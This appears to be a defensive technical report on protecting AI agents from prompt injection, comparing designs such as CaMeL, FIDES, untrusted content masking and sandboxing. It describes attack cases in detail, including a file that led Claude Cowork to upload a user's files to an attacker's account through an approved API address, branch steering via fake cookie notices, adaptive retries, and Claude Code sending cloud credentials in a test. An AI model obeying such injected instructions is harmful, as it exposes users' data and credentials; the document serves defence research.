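Approving a network address permits everything an attacker can do there, unless the defender also checks which account the agent is using. Claude Cowork could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's API, which it needs to work. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was on the approved list. Anthropic then changed the proxy to accept only the session's own access token.

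### A planner that never reads untrusted text

CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the agent's work between two models. The first, the planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program for the task before the agent reads anything else. The second, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check each tool call against a policy.

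*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to summarise all job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The planner's program fetches the records, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the summary to Julie. If one record contains an instruction to email the data to a stranger, no email goes out, because no line of the program sends one.

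CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program, but the text can still change the values the program uses. In the hiring example, the injected sentence could make the quarantined model report that the candidate is the best fit, and the program would pass this on to the employer.

The guarantee also fails if CaMeL agents mix instructions and data in the messages they send each other. In one test, a coordinating agent pasted the applicant summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, followed the injected instruction and emailed the data to the stranger. Sending instructions and data separately fixed this.

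In a test of five models on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. For example, a program might request readings for one period, receive readings for another and continue without detecting the mismatch.

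On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and separating instructions from data reduced it to zero. The benefit varied greatly between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 36% of cases but never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL reduced the number of tasks GPT-5.5 completed and had no measurable benefit against these fixed attacks, though it might still help against stronger ones.

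Planning ahead is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner has to prepare for every window and pop-up that might appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that plans for such tasks had about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of unrestricted agents built on frontier models.

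An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. If the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an advertisement that imitates one can get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't violate the guarantee, because the attacker hasn't added a step to the plan.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control uses taint tracking to restrict the real agent while it works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system that uses the same two kinds of label as AgentArmor (confidentiality and trustworthiness) and checks every tool call against a policy. For instance, a policy might forbid a payment if the recipient's account number came from an untrusted email.

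Unlike CaMeL's planner, the planner in FIDES chooses one action at a time, while the system hides untrusted results from it. The paper reports a modest drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo. FIDES's guarantee covers secrets that the agent copies or uses in a calculation, but not secrets that only affect which action it takes, as with the program that revealed a key by sending "yes" or "no" for each bit.

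Someone also has to write the policies. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because each new set of tasks would have needed extensive policies of its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, so their results measure only the effect of planning ahead.

### Untrusted Content Masking

A web agent can't easily plan a whole task before seeing the page, because it first has to find the buttons. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, show the agent the parts of a page that the site's owner controls and hide the rest. A customer review, for example, becomes a box with a label such as "review 3".

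If the agent needs information from the review, it sends a question to a quarantined model and specifies whether the answer must be yes or no, a number, a date, or a choice from a fixed list. If the question is whether the reviewer recommends the printer, the quarantined model can return only "yes" or "no", so an instruction in the review to visit another website can't reach the agent.

The team tested three models on 100 tasks across ten websites it had built. The agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, and the typical cost per task rose by 5% to 84%. On GitLab, a real application for managing software projects, four of 41 types of task became impossible because they needed free text, such as a contributor's name. Letting the user check and approve the extracted text made these tasks possible again.

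In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence and never with masking. This result depends on labelling the page correctly. When the researchers deliberately marked one untrusted field as trusted, 6% of attacks succeeded, about the same as when they only warned the agent about injections. They also had a language model label pages from their structure alone. Going by the published results, it missed about 7% of the kinds of untrusted element on Booking.com, about 10% on GitLab and none on Reddit.

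Masking also depends on the website's owner being honest. It wouldn't help with the printer page described earlier, because the shop itself had added the white sentence. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer of the right type. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent asks the quarantined model about each hidden project name in turn. An attacker uses their own project to trick the model into answering "yes", so the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project.

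### Tasks that depend on outside instructions

Most of these designs do well on AgentDojo partly because an agent can plan nearly all of the benchmark's tasks in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of the 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require it, such as a purchase where the checkout page tells the agent to log in first. The agent has to follow this harmless instruction and still ignore malicious ones. The table shows results with GPT-4o.

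| Defence | Method | Completed without an attack | Completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the allowed tools at the start | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the whole program at the start | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks any departures | 30% | 27% | 1% |
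| PIGuard | Classifier for injections | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| PromptGuard2 | Classifier for injections | 60% | 21% | 27% |

CaMeL stopped every attack because its agent never completed a task. A real user would probably have many simpler tasks, so a smaller share would fail. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which removed one way for a restricted agent to continue.

Screening should have an advantage on these tasks because it can let a helpful instruction through. Of the two classifiers in the table, however, PIGuard blocked helpful instructions along with malicious ones, and PromptGuard2 missed most of the attacks that worked. A screen that considers the user's task might do better. *Agent-Sentry* compares each action with earlier legitimate runs, and reports blocking 94.3% of otherwise successful injections and allowing 95.1% of harmless runs on AgentDojo and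 AgentDyn combined. But it needs a record of normal runs for the agent it protects, and the test didn't include attacks designed to evade it.

Containment is also weak when an add-on needs broad access. A backup skill, for example, has to read all the user's files and send them to a storage company. Any boundary that lets it do this also lets it copy the files to an attacker's account at the same company. If the defender first runs the skill on fake files and inspects its requests, they can see whose account receives the files. If it is an attacker's, the marketplace can remove the skill for everyone, whereas containment protects only the users who have set it up.

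### An attacker who can try again

The main objection to screening is that an attacker needs to get past it only once. If a filter misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one attack through. In practice, attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which is how they raised their success rate against MELON from zero to 90%.

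Anthropic's Gray Swan figures show the same problem. The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from about 0.1% on single attempts to 5–6% within 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had exactly a 0.1% chance of success, the expected rate would be 9.5%. The measured rate may be lower because every attempt fails on some of the benchmark's tasks, or because 0.1% is rounded. A 5–6% rate would still be too high for an agent that controls a company's bank account. An attacker with many targets doesn't need to retry, since at a 0.1% success rate, one message sent to a million agents would succeed about 1,000 times.

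A correctly set limit on what an agent can do remains just as effective under repeated attempts. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included instructions to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A screen for untrusted content would have had little to detect, since the instructions came from the user. Blocking access to the credentials file or the outside server would have prevented the theft every time.

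An attacker can still find a gap in the boundary by retrying, such as the approved address in Claude Cowork, and can then exploit it the same way until someone closes it. Anthropic therefore recommends designing the containment first and adding model training and classifiers as further protection.

### Cost per installation, page or action

The resources needed for testing depend mainly on how often a test runs and how many people can use the result. The next table uses times from earlier sections.

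| When the test runs | Example | Added time | Who can use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per skill version | SkillDetonate | 153 seconds | Everyone who installs that version |
| Once per page | BrowseSafe-Guard | About 0.08 seconds | Anyone who receives the same copy |
| Once per page | Loading scripts and one trial response | About 10 seconds | Anyone who receives the same copy |
| Before every action | AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 21 seconds per task | Only that user |

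If 10,000 people install a skill, its 153-second test takes about 0.015 seconds of machine time per person, and none of them has to wait. Users can't share a test that runs before each action, because it depends on the user's task and everything the agent has read so far.

A second model can judge each proposed call before it runs, which takes less computation than rerunning the agent. In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this model sees the user's request, the proposed call and a short summary of earlier steps, but not the untrusted text. If it objects, it explains why and the agent proposes another call. *AgentVisor* reports an attack success rate of 0.65% and an average loss of 1.45% in completed tasks, but it tests only handwritten attacks that didn't adapt to the defence. The system also carries out the agent's second proposal without checking it, which an attacker could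 try to exploit.

Containment adds little delay per action, but it takes work to set up and can cause other problems. Claude Code's sandbox starts quickly, while Claude Cowork has to start a virtual machine. At first, the agent itself ran inside that machine, so Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out of the machine and kept only the code that the agent runs inside it. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

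### When a slow test pays for itself

Suppose a quick scanner has already checked an item, and the defender is deciding whether to run a slow test as well. N people will rely on the result. The item is malicious with probability q, and a malicious item harms each of these people with probability h, at a loss of L. The slow test detects a share d of the malicious items that the scanner missed. The test costs c to run, wrongly flags a share f of harmless items, and each false alarm costs r. The test pays for itself if:

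NqhdL > c + f(1 − q)r

The left side is the expected loss that the test prevents, and the right side is the test's expected cost. The table compares three cases, all with d = 80% and f = 2%. All the values are assumptions except the share of malicious web pages, which is roughly what Khodayari and colleagues found. For the page and the email, c is the value of ten seconds of the user's time at $36 an hour.

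| | New skill | Ordinary web page | Email to an agent that can make payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rely on the test (N) | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the item is malicious (q) | 1% | 0.001% | 1% |
| Chance that it then does harm (h) | 30% | 1% | 5% |
| Loss per person harmed (L) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of running the test (c) | $0.20 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Cost of a false alarm (r) | $20 | $1 | $1 |
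| **Expected loss prevented** | **$240** | **$0.00008** | **$4** |
| **Expected cost** | **$0.60** | **$0.12** | **$0.12** |

Testing the skill would clearly be worthwhile even if only one person installed it. Testing an ordinary web page costs about 1,500 times as much as it saves, and would be worthwhile only if at least 1.5% of pages were malicious. The defender should therefore reserve the slow test for pages that a quick classifier flags or for tasks where a mistake would be very expensive.

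The email test is worth its cost because the possible loss is large. If the bank limited the agent's payments to a total of $100, the test would prevent an expected loss of only 4 cents, which is less than the 12 cents it costs. Limiting what an agent can do can therefore make some screening unnecessary.

A test can also save more than it costs without making the agent safe. If attackers learned to evade the email test and its detection rate fell from 80% to 10%, the test would still prevent an expected loss of $0.50 per email at a cost of $0.12. But the remaining expected loss would be $4.50 per email, so the user would need a payment limit much more than a better filter.

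### Keeping the test environment safe

A sandbox runs content that may be hostile, sometimes with a live internet connection, so a badly built one can cause the harm that screening is supposed to prevent. In 2026, misconfigured evaluations let AI models reach the systems of real organisations.

Wherever possible, the test should use simulated services, like the imitation email tool in the printer example, so that a mistake in the test's instructions can't affect a real person.

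No real password or key should enter the sandbox. The defender can use markers, as SkillDetonate does, or open a test account that holds nothing valuable and cancel it afterwards. Claude Cowork follows a similar rule in everyday use. It keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately.

The sandbox should block outgoing traffic by default. If a program does nothing without a connection, the defender can allow specific addresses. Any live connection should be separate from the organisation's own network, and if a service requires a login, the connection should work only with the test account. Otherwise, data could leave through an approved address, as happened in Claude Cowork.

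The defender should build these boundaries from widely used software where possible. Anthropic reports that the standard virtual machines and containers in its products held up, but its custom-built proxy failed.

Test records can be dangerous too, because they may contain working injections. After the credentials test, someone at Anthropic shared the successful prompt on Slack, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Such records are safer stored where no agent can read them.
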